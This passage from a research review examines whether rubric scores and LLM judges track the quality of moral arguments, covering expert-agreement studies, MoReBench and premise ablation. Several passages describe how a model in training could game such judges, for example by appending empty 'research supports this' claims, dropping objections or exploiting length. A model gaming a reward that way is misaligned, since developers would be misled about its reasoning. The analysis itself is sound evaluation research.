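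A model in training could learn to game even good questions if they are predictable. Half of the good questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, asking how the speaker addressed some matter or what evidence the speaker gave for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also relied on a template about evidence, though it chose better claims to ask about. The model in training could write "research supports this" after every claim. It could also add that Lindqvist is a respected authority and that her colleagues agree, which would answer the scheme's questions with more assertions.

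The rule against questions that fit any text could also apply to answers. The sentence "Research supports this" would then earn no credit, while one explaining why a pension resembles a donation could. A model might respond by leaving out experts and analogies, since an essay without them gives a questioner less to ask about. The judge would therefore also have to penalize essays that contain too little to question.

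Questions about authority are easier to defend because someone can check whether Lindqvist exists and what she wrote. To assess the pension analogy, the judge has to decide whether it matters that the donor is dead and gains nothing, and people who disagree about opt-out donation may also disagree about that.

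## Do criterion scores agree with experts' overall judgement of an argument?

A checklist score stands in for an expert's opinion of the whole argument, so researchers can test it by having people rate the same arguments both ways. They have done this mostly with short posts from debate websites. Some of the topics are moral, but others, like banning plastic water bottles, are mainly questions of policy or fact.

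### Three experts and 304 arguments

The main source is the corpus that Wachsmuth and colleagues published with their taxonomy in 2017. It contains 320 posts, ten for each side of 16 topics. Half were the posts that crowdworkers had earlier found most convincing, so the sample leans towards better arguments. Three of the researchers rated every post as low, medium or high on the taxonomy's fifteen dimensions, including overall quality. The results cover the 304 posts that all three considered to be arguments.

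In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) for whichever two experts agreed most on that dimension.

| Dimension | Agreement | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Global acceptability | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 0.70 |
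| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Arrangement | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Credibility | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | – |

The correlations look encouraging for a rubric based on informal logic. Overall quality correlates much more strongly with cogency than with clarity or appropriate style, and its correlation with local sufficiency, the dimension closest to support, is 0.74.

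The agreement figures are less encouraging, and they overstate agreement because they leave out the expert who agreed least. All three experts gave the same overall rating to only 44.1% of the posts. Agreement was even lower in an earlier pilot with seven raters, where alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. After the pilot, the researchers discussed their disagreements and rewrote the guidelines.

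The 0.68 correlation for global sufficiency is also weaker evidence than it seems. By majority vote, the experts rated 231 posts low on rebutting objections, 72 medium and only one high, a post against banning bottled water that answered the complaint about plastic waste by pointing to compostable bottles. Wachsmuth and colleagues explain that few of the posts rebut anything. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between posts with little or no rebuttal and posts with some. It can't show whether experts rate an essay with a good rebuttal above one with a token counterargument, which is the comparison that matters for a trained model.

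### The halo effect and the reliability ceiling

Each correlation in the table is between an expert's scores on one dimension and the same expert's overall scores, averaged over the three experts. The correlations may therefore partly reflect a halo effect, in which raters who like an argument give it higher scores on every dimension.

Suppose sufficiency and clarity are unrelated in a set of essays, and a rater's perception of each has a variance of 1. The rater also adds the same bonus to both scores, based on how much she likes the essay. If the bonus has a variance of 1, the two scores will correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If its variance is 4, they will correlate at 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, even though the essays are the same and sufficiency and clarity are still unrelated.

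For example, one expert gave a post in favour of banning plastic bottles the top mark on thirteen of the fifteen dimensions, while another did so on only one. The second expert may just have been stricter. A halo creates a correlation because the rater is generous to some essays and not to others, whereas strictness alone doesn't, since it lowers all of a rater's scores by the same amount.

Disagreement between raters has the opposite effect and limits how high a correlation can go. Suppose an expert's rating is the argument's true quality plus a personal error, and the two have equal variance. Half of the variance in the ratings then comes from quality, so their reliability is 0.5. A perfect score, equal to the true quality, would correlate with this expert's ratings at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A second expert of the same kind would correlate with the first at only 0.5. A checklist score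 that correlates at 0.6 with one expert's ratings therefore agrees with that expert better than a colleague would, though a developer might call the score mediocre.

In general, the correlation one can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings. Averaging several experts raises the ceiling. With a single-rater reliability of 0.5, the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.87, and the average of ten has a ceiling of 0.95.

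The same formula suggests how much the halo may matter in the 2017 corpus. The alphas in the table, 0.44 for cogency and 0.51 for overall quality, can serve as rough reliabilities. With these values, one expert's cogency scores should correlate with another expert's overall scores at only about 0.47, even if true cogency and true overall quality were identical. The observed correlation between the same expert's cogency and overall scores is 0.84. Much of that correlation must therefore come from something that affects both of an expert's scores but not a colleague's.

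That something could be a halo or a consistent personal standard, as when an expert who insists on evidence gives lower scores for both cogency and overall quality to an essay that has none. The estimate is also rough, because differences in strictness between experts lower alpha but not a correlation. A direct test would correlate each expert's criterion scores with the other experts' overall scores, which would take little work because the corpus is public. This test would remove the effect of personal halos, but not of a halo that all the experts shared, such as a liking for fluent prose.

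The idea that an argument has a true quality is easier to defend for some arguments than for others. If two experts rate an essay on euthanasia differently because they disagree about what a moral premise needs, neither has made an error, and averaging their ratings gives a score that neither would endorse.

### When different people give the two ratings

A second study, *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), avoids the personal halo by comparing experts' ratings with other people's preferences. Crowdworkers had already chosen the more convincing post in each of 736 pairs from the same corpus and given reasons. The researchers checked whether the experts' average ratings put the two posts in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Without ties, a tau of 0.64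 would mean that 82% of the pairs matched.

Overall quality reached 0.64, the highest of the fifteen dimensions, but most of the others were close. Cogency was at 0.59, no higher than effectiveness, and arrangement, which concerns only whether the parts come in the right order, was at 0.62. Only credibility, clarity and emotional appeal were at 0.50 or below.

The reasons crowdworkers gave often did not correlate most strongly with the matching dimension in the experts' ratings. In the 16 pairs where crowdworkers said the weaker post used irrelevant reasons, tau was 0.45 for the experts' ratings of local relevance and 0.80 for local acceptability. Sixteen pairs are too few to prove much, but Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that some dimensions are hard to separate in practice.

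The crowdworkers were also choosing the argument that convinced them more, which is not the same as choosing the one that better supports its conclusion. In one pair, both posts claimed that advancing the common good is better than pursuing personal goals. The winning post cited Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King, among others, as people honoured for advancing the common good. The losing post said that it is better to give than to receive. The crowdworkers found the winning post more credible and better thought through. Its examples show that people admire those who serve others, but someone could accept all of them and still doubt the conclusion.

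The same study had 102 crowdworkers rate the 304 posts on all fifteen dimensions, with ten ratings for each post. The crowd matched the experts better on overall quality than on whether an argument's premises were enough. Agreement between the average crowd and expert ratings was 0.43 for overall quality, 0.27 for cogency, 0.18 for local sufficiency, and −0.17, worse than chance, for global sufficiency. Giving reliable raters more weight raised agreement to 0.38 for cogency and 0.31 for local sufficiency, still below overall quality. When the researchers split the ten ratings into two groups of five, agreement with the experts on cogency was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other.

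Simpler instructions help crowdworkers agree with experts. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, built a much larger corpus of 5,285 texts from question-and-answer forums, debate forums and restaurant reviews. Their four expert raters, who had advanced degrees in linguistics, had trouble telling the fifteen dimensions apart, so the researchers asked for only four scores, on cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, and turned the finer dimensions into guiding questions. To test the new instructions, they had crowdworkers rate 200 of the 2017 posts again. Agreement with the original experts was 0.46 on cogency and 0.55 on overall quality, compared with 0.27 and 0.43 for the earlier crowd.

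The kind of text mattered even more. In the new corpus, agreement between experts and crowdworkers on overall quality was 0.53 for forum answers, 0.33 for reviews and 0.19 for debate posts. Their agreement on the cogency of debate posts was 0.14, which is the most discouraging figure in the corpus because debates are the closest of the three to ethical argument.

Some of the disagreement arose because the experts interpreted the same text differently. One debate post defended censorship by arguing that free speech might lead people to challenge "Our Leader", and that without free speech "we wouldn't need those firing squads". One linguist read the post literally and gave it 1 out of 5 for effectiveness, while another read it as ironic and gave it 5. Both gave it 4 for cogency, but the first gave it 2 overall and the second gave it 4.

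Lauscher and colleagues also tried predicting the human scores from the number of characters alone. For debate posts, length correlated with overall quality at 0.42 and with cogency at 0.44. A language model trained on the debate scores reached only 0.51 on overall quality. A respectable correlation with human judgement on these posts is therefore possible without reading them. The raters weren't necessarily wrong to give longer posts higher scores, since longer posts have room for more reasons.

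### Judging the parts and judging the whole

People who mark student work face the same choice between criteria and an overall verdict. The education researcher Royce Sadler criticises the use of criteria fixed in advance, which is the subject of *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009). In notes for a keynote lecture, Sadler describes two models. In analytic judgement, the marker applies several criteria chosen before seeing the work. In holistic judgement, the marker first decides how good the work is as a whole and then gives reasons for that decision. Sadler argues that the analytic model dominates many areas of education despite weak theoretical backing, and that it often leads to unsound judgements as a result.

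His distinction suggests another reading of the 2017 correlations. The experts may have first formed a view of a post and then chosen criterion scores that explained it. In that case, a correlation of 0.84 would be expected and wouldn't indicate a mistake. But the criterion scores would be based on the overall judgement, so they couldn't serve as independent evidence for it. A judge model that works through a checklist follows a different process, even if it uses the same definitions as the experts.

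A list of criteria fixed in advance can omit something that matters in a particular essay, such as whether its main analogy holds. Even a complete list can weight the criteria wrongly, because how much a flaw matters depends on the rest of the essay.

An automated evaluator can label every part of an essay's argument correctly and still weigh a flaw differently from human annotators. *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation* (Rocha, Cozman and Villata, 2026) presents MiDiQE, which is designed to extract an essay's claims, premises and objections, estimate the strength of the links between them, and apply formal rules to decide whether the main claim survives. One student essay called for stronger censorship of violence in the media, partly on the grounds that excessive violence misleads the public, but it also said that violence is a fact of the real world and has to be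 reported. MiDiQE treated the second statement as defeating the first, and the main claim as depending on the first, so it rejected the essay. All the components and links were correctly labelled. The human annotators had noticed the same flaw but thought it minor.

With weighted sums, easy points could make up for missing support. MiDiQE's rule had the opposite problem of being too strict, since an essay with several reasons can lose one and still support its conclusion.

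Overall judgement has drawbacks too. An unexplained grade is hard to dispute and can hide a marker's dislike of the conclusion. Experts in the 2017 corpus agreed slightly more on overall quality, but this doesn't settle whether holistic judgement is more reliable. They also rated fourteen other dimensions of the same posts, so their overall ratings were hardly independent of the criteria.

### Models as raters

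The 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. Two papers from 2026 are more informative, though each has a problem with its human ratings.

Rocha and colleagues tested MiDiQE on 172 essays that ChatGPT had written on 86 topics in the GPT-3.5 era. The human score for each essay was the average of three criteria: the absence of contradictions, repeated arguments and irrelevant content. MiDiQE sorted the essays into good and bad with a macro-F1 of 81.2, compared with 72.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 62.1 for GPT-4. The researchers conclude that it approximates how people see the quality of an essay. But the result shows agreement between two lists of criteria rather than with an overall judgement, and none of the three human criteria covers whether the reasons are strong enough.

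Rocha and colleagues also chose between two versions of MiDiQE by their results on these same essays, so the 81.2 is probably higher than a test on new essays would give. The version they rejected, which also estimated how strongly the reasons support the claims, scored 65.4. The version they kept assumes that all support is perfect, so it can miss weak reasons. In an example they give, a student argued that paid work is good for children because it makes them responsible and teaches them the value of money. The annotators found these reasons weak and the essay bad, but MiDiQE passed it.

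A separate test used 402 student essays, with target scores from a formula that can penalize an essay for answering an objection. Suppose the support for an essay's main claim comes to 93 out of 100. If the essay mentions no objection, its score is 93. If it raises an objection and answers it at least as strongly, its score is the average of the objection's strength, the rebuttal's strength and the 93. With an objection and a rebuttal both worth 80, the score is (80 + 80 + 93)/3, or 84. With both at 40, it is 58. The formula discourages token counterarguments, but it also lowers the score for answering a fairly strong objection, so a model trained on such scores could learn to leave objections out.

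The other paper is the comparison of twelve open models by Ocampo and colleagues. Its human verdicts came from single crowdworkers, not experts. There were 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments, and a model could also declare a tie. The researchers then turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ such that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

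An argument with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. The best model was Llama-70B, which was shown three examples of human verdicts on the same topic. The table compares it with a program that always answers "A".

| Quality | Same choice as the crowdworker, always "A" | Same choice, Llama-70B | Rank correlation, always "A" | Rank correlation, Llama-70B |
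|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 48.3% | 53.0% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Rhetorical | 45.6% | 52.8% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Dialectical | 46.8% | 53.0% | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Llama-70B picked the same answer as the crowdworker only five to seven points more often than the program that didn't use the arguments. Its ranking was much better than the program's because a ranking pools many comparisons, which cancels some of the noise. Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, which they call moderate. Kappa is normally 0 at chance, but in their results random guessing scores 0.28 to 0.29 and always answering "A" scores 0.41 to 0.44, so the 0.49 isn't comparable with kappas from other studies.

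The figures for the three kinds of quality were almost the same, so Ocampo and colleagues infer that the three are about equally hard to judge. The halo effect could again explain the similar figures, if both the model and the crowdworkers were mostly responding to one general impression.

A model's consistency did not predict its agreement with people. When given no examples, Mistral-7B gave the same verdicts in all three runs, but it matched the crowdworkers in only 27% of comparisons, fewer than random guessing would. Models also agreed with each other more than with people. The rankings by Llama-70B and another large model, Qwen2.5-72B, correlated at about 0.83, while each correlated with the human ranking at less than 0.5. Noise in the human verdicts could explain part of that difference. The models might also share preferences that people lack, in which case a second model would be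 a poor check on the first. All twelve models are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, and newer ones may agree with people more.

### Arguments written to score well

Nobody had optimized the arguments in these studies for the scores. The people on the debate websites were trying to win a debate or give their opinion, and ChatGPT wrote its essays from ordinary prompts. A correlation measured on such texts depends on how their authors write as well as on the score.

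A rubric item might give a point for raising an objection and replying to it. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 human essays, 400 of the 500 well-supported essays earn this point, as do 100 of the 500 poorly supported ones. The point then correlates with support at 0.6, and an essay that earns it has an 80% chance of being well supported. People who think carefully about their reasons also tend to think about objections, so earning the point is a useful sign of careful thinking.

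Now a developer trains a model on the item until every essay it writes earns the point. If half of those essays are well supported, an essay that earns the point has a 50% chance of being well supported, so the item no longer distinguishes good essays from bad ones. This happens even though the judge makes no new mistakes, because the item was informative only while some essays left the objection out.

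Length would fail in the same way. It predicted the quality of human debate posts about as well as many methods that were more elaborate, but a model rewarded for length could write ten times as much without adding a reason. Clear structure, confident wording and the standard phrases of argument probably also correlate with quality partly because careful human writers use them more.

A score's correlation with quality doesn't reliably predict how much selecting on that score will improve quality. Under the simple normal model from earlier, choosing the best of sixteen drafts by a score that correlates with quality at 0.47 should raise quality by 0.47 × 1.77, or about 0.83 standard deviations. This assumes that the score tracks quality as well among high-scoring drafts as among ordinary ones. That assumption failed badly in the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the weak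 judge had done nearly as well as the strong one on ordinary responses, but the panel rejected most of the new credit it gave in those runs.

No comparable figures exist for moral arguments. To get them, researchers would have to mix a trained model's arguments with its earlier ones, hide the scores, and ask experts to judge each argument overall. They would also have to repeat this as training continues, because a correlation that holds after a hundred steps may be gone after four hundred.

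## What have philosophers' rubrics shown about models' moral reasoning?

Philosophers have also written rubrics for particular moral dilemmas, and two research groups disagree about what models' scores on them mean. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. The fourteen models tested averaged 55 out of 100 for the reasoning they wrote before answering. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such scores understate how well the models reason because many criteria are badly worded. When they reworded 44% of the criteria, the score of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, rose from 70 to 89 for the same answers.

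### How the rubrics work

About three fifths of the dilemmas are requests for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. The rest are about what an AI system should do when it makes the decision itself. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert then revised the list.

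An answer earns the weight of each good feature it has and each fault it avoids, with the negative weights on faults counted as positive. Its score is the share of the total weight it earns. Good features carry about 90% of that total, so these rubrics put about as much of their weight on what an answer includes as the medical and science rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. An answer with no good features and no faults would score about 10 out of 100.

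In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to press on to the summit. If the team turns back, it will lose its only chance this season to collect data that might help treat oxygen deprivation, but Alex, the most reliable climber, is showing early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria worth 51 points in total. An answer earns 3 points for explaining how its reasoning justifies its conclusion, and another 3 for repeating the dilemma's statement that Maya, the team's physiologist, wants to continue. An answer that met every criterion except the one on justification would score 48 out of 51, or 94%.

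### Checking the scores

To check the grading, Chiu and colleagues had three models answer 100 of the dilemmas. Two experts then independently marked which criteria each answer met, giving 7,176 pairs of verdicts. Chiu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and call the agreement excellent. But a table in their paper lists a macro-F1 of 74.9 for the second expert, measured against the first. If both experts marked about the same number of criteria as met, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50. The reported 0.75 may be the macro-F1, mislabeled as kappa.

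The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B as their judge, which was also the strong judge in the medical training runs. Its macro-F1 against the first expert was 77.2, slightly higher than the second expert's. GPT-5 reached 77.9 but cost about 80 times as much.

In one of the paper's own examples, the judge probably made a mistake. An AI chess tutor must decide whether to help its students less, and a criterion requires the reasoning to consider that students whose thinking is stunted will do worse in tournaments. The judge passed GPT-5-mini's reasoning, which mentions the coaches' worry about critical thinking and the approaching championship but never says that the students would play worse. The judge seems to have supplied the connection itself, as judges often did in the medical runs.

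Chiu and colleagues also tested whether better reasoning scores higher on the rubrics. For each of 30 dilemmas, experts wrote three arguments of about 500 words, at the levels of a middle-school pupil, a college student and a trained philosopher. The scores differed significantly between the three levels. However, for the weakest arguments, the experts were told to ignore important considerations and leave out many of the people affected. Such arguments would score lower on a rubric that mostly counts considerations, whether or not the rubric could assess how well claims were supported. The test didn't include an argument that mentioned all the relevant considerations without supporting its claims.

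A second group of experts wrote philosopher-level arguments for the opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first group, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.56). Chiu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics don't favour either side, but the test could easily miss such a bias. The first group's conclusions were chosen at random, so if every rubric gave ten extra points to one of the two conclusions, each group would have argued for about half of the favoured ones and the averages would still have been similar. A better test would measure the size of the gap between the two scores within each dilemma, regardless of which side scored higher. The instructions also let rubric writers require a particular decision in some cases, mainly when the AI system has to act.

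### Scores, length and model size

The main results concern thinking traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. For some commercial models, researchers can see only a summary of this text.

| Dimension | What its criteria check | Share of criteria | Satisfied in thinking traces | Satisfied in final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
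| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Logical process | How the considerations combine to justify the conclusion | 24.2% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | The available actions and what they would lead to | 16.1% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical process in thinking traces, but the fourteen figures in its table average 47.9%. The text's figure for clear process is also lower than the table's, so the text may describe an earlier set of results. Logical process has the lowest score in both, but in the table it is only about two points below the next lowest dimension.

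Final answers did much better than thinking traces, partly because some traces are little more than plans. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32.3% of the criteria for helpful outcomes in its traces and 67.4% in its final answers, so it usually became more definite when it answered. In its trace for a dilemma about distributing COVID tests, for example, it wrote that it should provide a balanced analysis but didn't say what it would recommend, which on its own looks like performative balance.

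Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4's traces scored 57.1, while the larger Claude Opus 4.1's scored 50.9. The 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS scored 57.7, and the 120-billion-parameter version scored 50.8. In both cases the smaller model wrote much more, which gave it more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Length doesn't explain every case, because Gemini 2.5 Flash outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro with slightly shorter traces.

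To discourage long answers, the researchers also report a corrected score:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{score} \times \frac{1000}{\text{average length in characters}}$$

Sonnet's traces averaged 1,898 characters and Opus's 1,272, so their corrected scores were 30.1 and 40.0. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But the formula penalizes length so heavily that an answer twice as long needs twice the raw score to get the same corrected score. A model that wrote only 100 characters, met no positive criterion and committed no fault would have its 10 points multiplied by ten, giving it a corrected score of about 100, more than twice that of any model tested. A developer who optimized for the corrected score could therefore end up with arguments too short to contain any reasons.

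### Were the models underrated?

Zhu and Lazar object that a good essay on a dilemma doesn't have to mention every relevant consideration, so leaving some out is not a sign of poor reasoning. They instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing a rubric for each dilemma. GPT-OSS-120B then checked whether each model's rubric included the point of each human criterion. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three frontier models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' content, weighted by importance. The same models' essays scored only 68 to 72 against the philosophers' rubrics.

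Much weaker models did almost as well on this test. Llama 3.1 8B, whose essays scored only 53.5, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. Either small models know about as many moral considerations as frontier models, or the judge will match most points to something in any long list of sensible criteria. GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the philosophers about 23, which gave the judge more chances to find a match. A cruder comparison, based on similar wording, found no close match in the models' rubrics for 46.5% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar warn that this method is not sensitive to moral content, so the true figure probably lies between the two methods' estimates.

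The models' rubrics also contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' did, even on dilemmas selected to favour the philosophers. Nearly half of the models' unique points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as whether the answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion or presents the dilemma in a balanced way. In one dilemma, a journalist considers writing about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosophers' rubric included the points that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the other band members might be blameless. Only GPT-5.4's included the journalist's possible bias as a lifelong fan and the advice to consult an editor. Of these four points, only the advice is general enough to suit almost any dilemma in journalism.

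Zhu and Lazar then examined the wording of the criteria. The philosophers had been instructed to write criteria describing something most good answers would contain, not a step in one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against that rule and proposed rewrites for those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%, and GPT-OSS-120B rescored the models' existing answers.

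| Score | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |
| Lowest and highest model | 63.4 and 75.1 | 84.2 and 91.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Five models, rewritten criteria only | 52.0 to 59.3 | 94.2 to 96.5 |
| Same five models, unchanged criteria only | 84.2 to 88.4 | 84.6 to 88.2 |

Zhu and Lazar infer that the original scores underrated the models. The rise in scores could also mean that the new criteria give credit for little more than mentioning a topic, in which case they would no longer distinguish good reasoning from poor.

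### Fairer criteria or easier ones?

There is good evidence that the original scores were a poor measure of how badly models reason. One criterion, about a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college, required the answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was suitable and humane. GPT-5.4's answer failed it but met a model-written criterion about the dog's welfare and whether the room was suitable. It is hard to see how a judge could check whether the assessment was honest.

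Zhu and Lazar also say that, without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether 60% is a good score. The expert arguments that Chiu and colleagues collected for 30 dilemmas allow a rough comparison. If the experts and models were scored on the same scale, as the paper implies, the philosopher-level arguments earned 53 and 55, while the models' final answers averaged 72. Length probably explains some of the gap, since the models averaged about 4,900 characters (roughly 800 words) and the experts wrote about 500 words. But if experts trying to reason well score 55, a model's score of 60 or 70 doesn't show that it reasons badly.

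The new scores are no better than the old ones as evidence that models reason well. Models satisfied 84% to 88% of the unchanged criteria, which had already passed the generality check, and 94% to 97% of the rewritten ones. If rewriting had only brought criteria up to the same standard, one might expect similar figures for both sets. The gap suggests that many of the rewritten criteria are easier than the unchanged ones, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the two sets cover different points.

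The rewritten criteria support the same conclusion. In one dilemma, a patient hesitates to take medication that a therapist recommends. An original criterion required the answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The complaint about this criterion is fair, because a good answer could easily leave that out. The new version asks the answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and consider the patient's reasons for hesitating. Almost any answer on the subject would do both, even if it weighed them badly.

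The share of criteria rewritten also depended on how strictly the model applied the check. Zhu and Lazar had three models check a sample of the criteria, and GPT-5.4, which had chosen the criteria to rewrite, was the strictest. Only 23.8% of the philosophers' criteria failed the check with all three models, about half the share that was rewritten. This failure rate was still four times the rate for criteria written by models, so the philosophers had broken the rule more often.

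Zhu and Lazar observe that many human criteria were compound, for example requiring an answer both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affects the reasoning. In a dilemma about retracting a scientific paper, one philosopher's criterion required the answer to state the possible legal consequences and how they affect the argument. DeepSeek V3.2's answer failed it but met a model-written criterion that only required it to acknowledge the legal risks. The extra condition is valuable here because it distinguishes a consideration that affects the reasoning from one that is merely mentioned. Splitting the criterion in two would have followed the instructions and kept that condition.

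Zhu and Lazar do not report scoring the existing pupil-level, student-level and philosopher-level arguments again with the rewritten criteria, which would test the new wording directly. If the weakest arguments still scored well below the best, the new wording would be fairer without being too easy. If all three levels scored around 90, it would be useless for telling them apart.

They divide moral reasoning into identifying relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Their method also doesn't test the last step, which is the quality closest to support. They write that testing it would require checks for fallacies and for coherence with the main argument, which the rubrics can't provide. An answer could therefore score 90 even if its own reasons count against the action it recommends.

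Neither study trained a model on the rubrics or used them to choose among drafts. Both gave models a dilemma and asked for reasoning and a decision, so the scores don't directly measure rubric gaming, but they do show a developer's starting point. Two small models already satisfied 94.4% of the rewritten criteria, so training on those criteria could improve scores only a little, and the criteria would do little to distinguish one draft from another. Scores on the original criteria have more room to rise, but some of that rise would come only from adding considerations.

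### Readers' ratings and moral competence

Having people compare answers avoids some problems of a checklist, but the results depend on the dilemmas and the raters. For *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had nearly 600 members of the public compare pairs of answers in each of two experiments. The raters chose the better answer separately on five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons for them, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information was needed.

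The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas and compared six models with people who were not philosophers. No model did significantly worse than the people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The differences were modest. GPT-4o's largest advantage was in identifying relevant features, where its answer would beat a human's in about 58% of comparisons.

In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished stories that had less morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst and would win about 41% of comparisons with a human answer. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The researchers compared the models with the best of several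 human answers to each dilemma, not an average one, and they acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the raters. All six models are now old.

The result still matters for MoReBench because its dilemmas mostly state their moral features openly. The Himalayan dilemma mentions the grant funding, the team's reputation, the possible medical benefits and the risk to Alex, and the rubric gives points for each. A model can earn many of those points by paraphrasing the dilemma.

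Kilov and colleagues also included answers by professional moral philosophers in the second experiment, and the raters did not prefer them to the other human answers on any task. Perhaps the other people reasoned just as well about these everyday situations, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise what the philosophers did better. The same doubt about raters applies to the result in the title of *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), which Zhu and Lazar cite as evidence for the optimistic view.

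*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. According to Zhu and Lazar, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues argue that current evaluations show at most performance, and that competence requires more than acceptable outputs. A rubric score is evidence of performance, and training a model on the rubric would make the score weaker evidence of competence.

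The roadmap also raises a problem for rubrics that add up points for separate criteria. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), one of the roadmap's three main concerns is that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. In the Himalayan dilemma, Maya says she can monitor Alex safely, but years of grant funding depend on continuing. The rubric gives 3 points for noting that she wants to continue and 2 for noting that the funding is at risk, but none for recognizing that the funding is a reason to doubt her assurance.

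## Does the score fall when an argument loses its support?

An essay's rubric score doesn't show which parts of the essay earned it. Premise ablation is one way to find out. A researcher removes or disables a premise, has the judge score the essay again, and checks whether the score falls along with the support. The earlier edits to medical answers applied the same idea, and removing the key recommendation barely changed the reward.

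### Taking a premise out of Version A

The procedure has five steps:

1. Mark the conclusion and the premises that support it.
2. Make an ablated version by deleting one premise, negating it, or replacing it with a sentence that gives no support. Leave the style and the other sentences alone.
3. Make a control version by deleting an equally long sentence that gives no support.
4. Have the judge score each version several times, separately, and average the scores.
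5. Subtract the ablated version's average from the control's.

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{score of the control version} - \text{score of the ablated version}$$

Version A of the organ donation argument has no idle sentence to delete, so the researcher has to add one, such as "Several countries have debated the choice between the two rules in recent years, and newspapers there have printed many long articles and letters on the subject." This sentence has 26 words, the same number as Version A's reason about willing donors who never register. Deleting the idle sentence gives the control version, and deleting the reason instead gives the ablated version.

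The researcher can also swap the reason for an empty one of the same length: "Organ donation is one of the most generous things that a person can do, and a caring society will want to honour and encourage such generosity." This praises donation but gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other. The control for a swap is a paraphrase of the original reason.

The table shows invented scores out of 100 from three imaginary judges. One scores how well the argument is supported, one favours long essays, and one counts sentences that look like reasons.

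| Version of the essay | Follows support | Favours length | Counts reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A with the idle sentence | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Idle sentence deleted (control) | 79 | 70 | 78 |
| Reason deleted | 61 | 69 | 60 |
| Sensitivity to deletion | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Reason paraphrased (control) | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Reason swapped for the empty one | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| Sensitivity to the swap | 20 | 0 | 0 |

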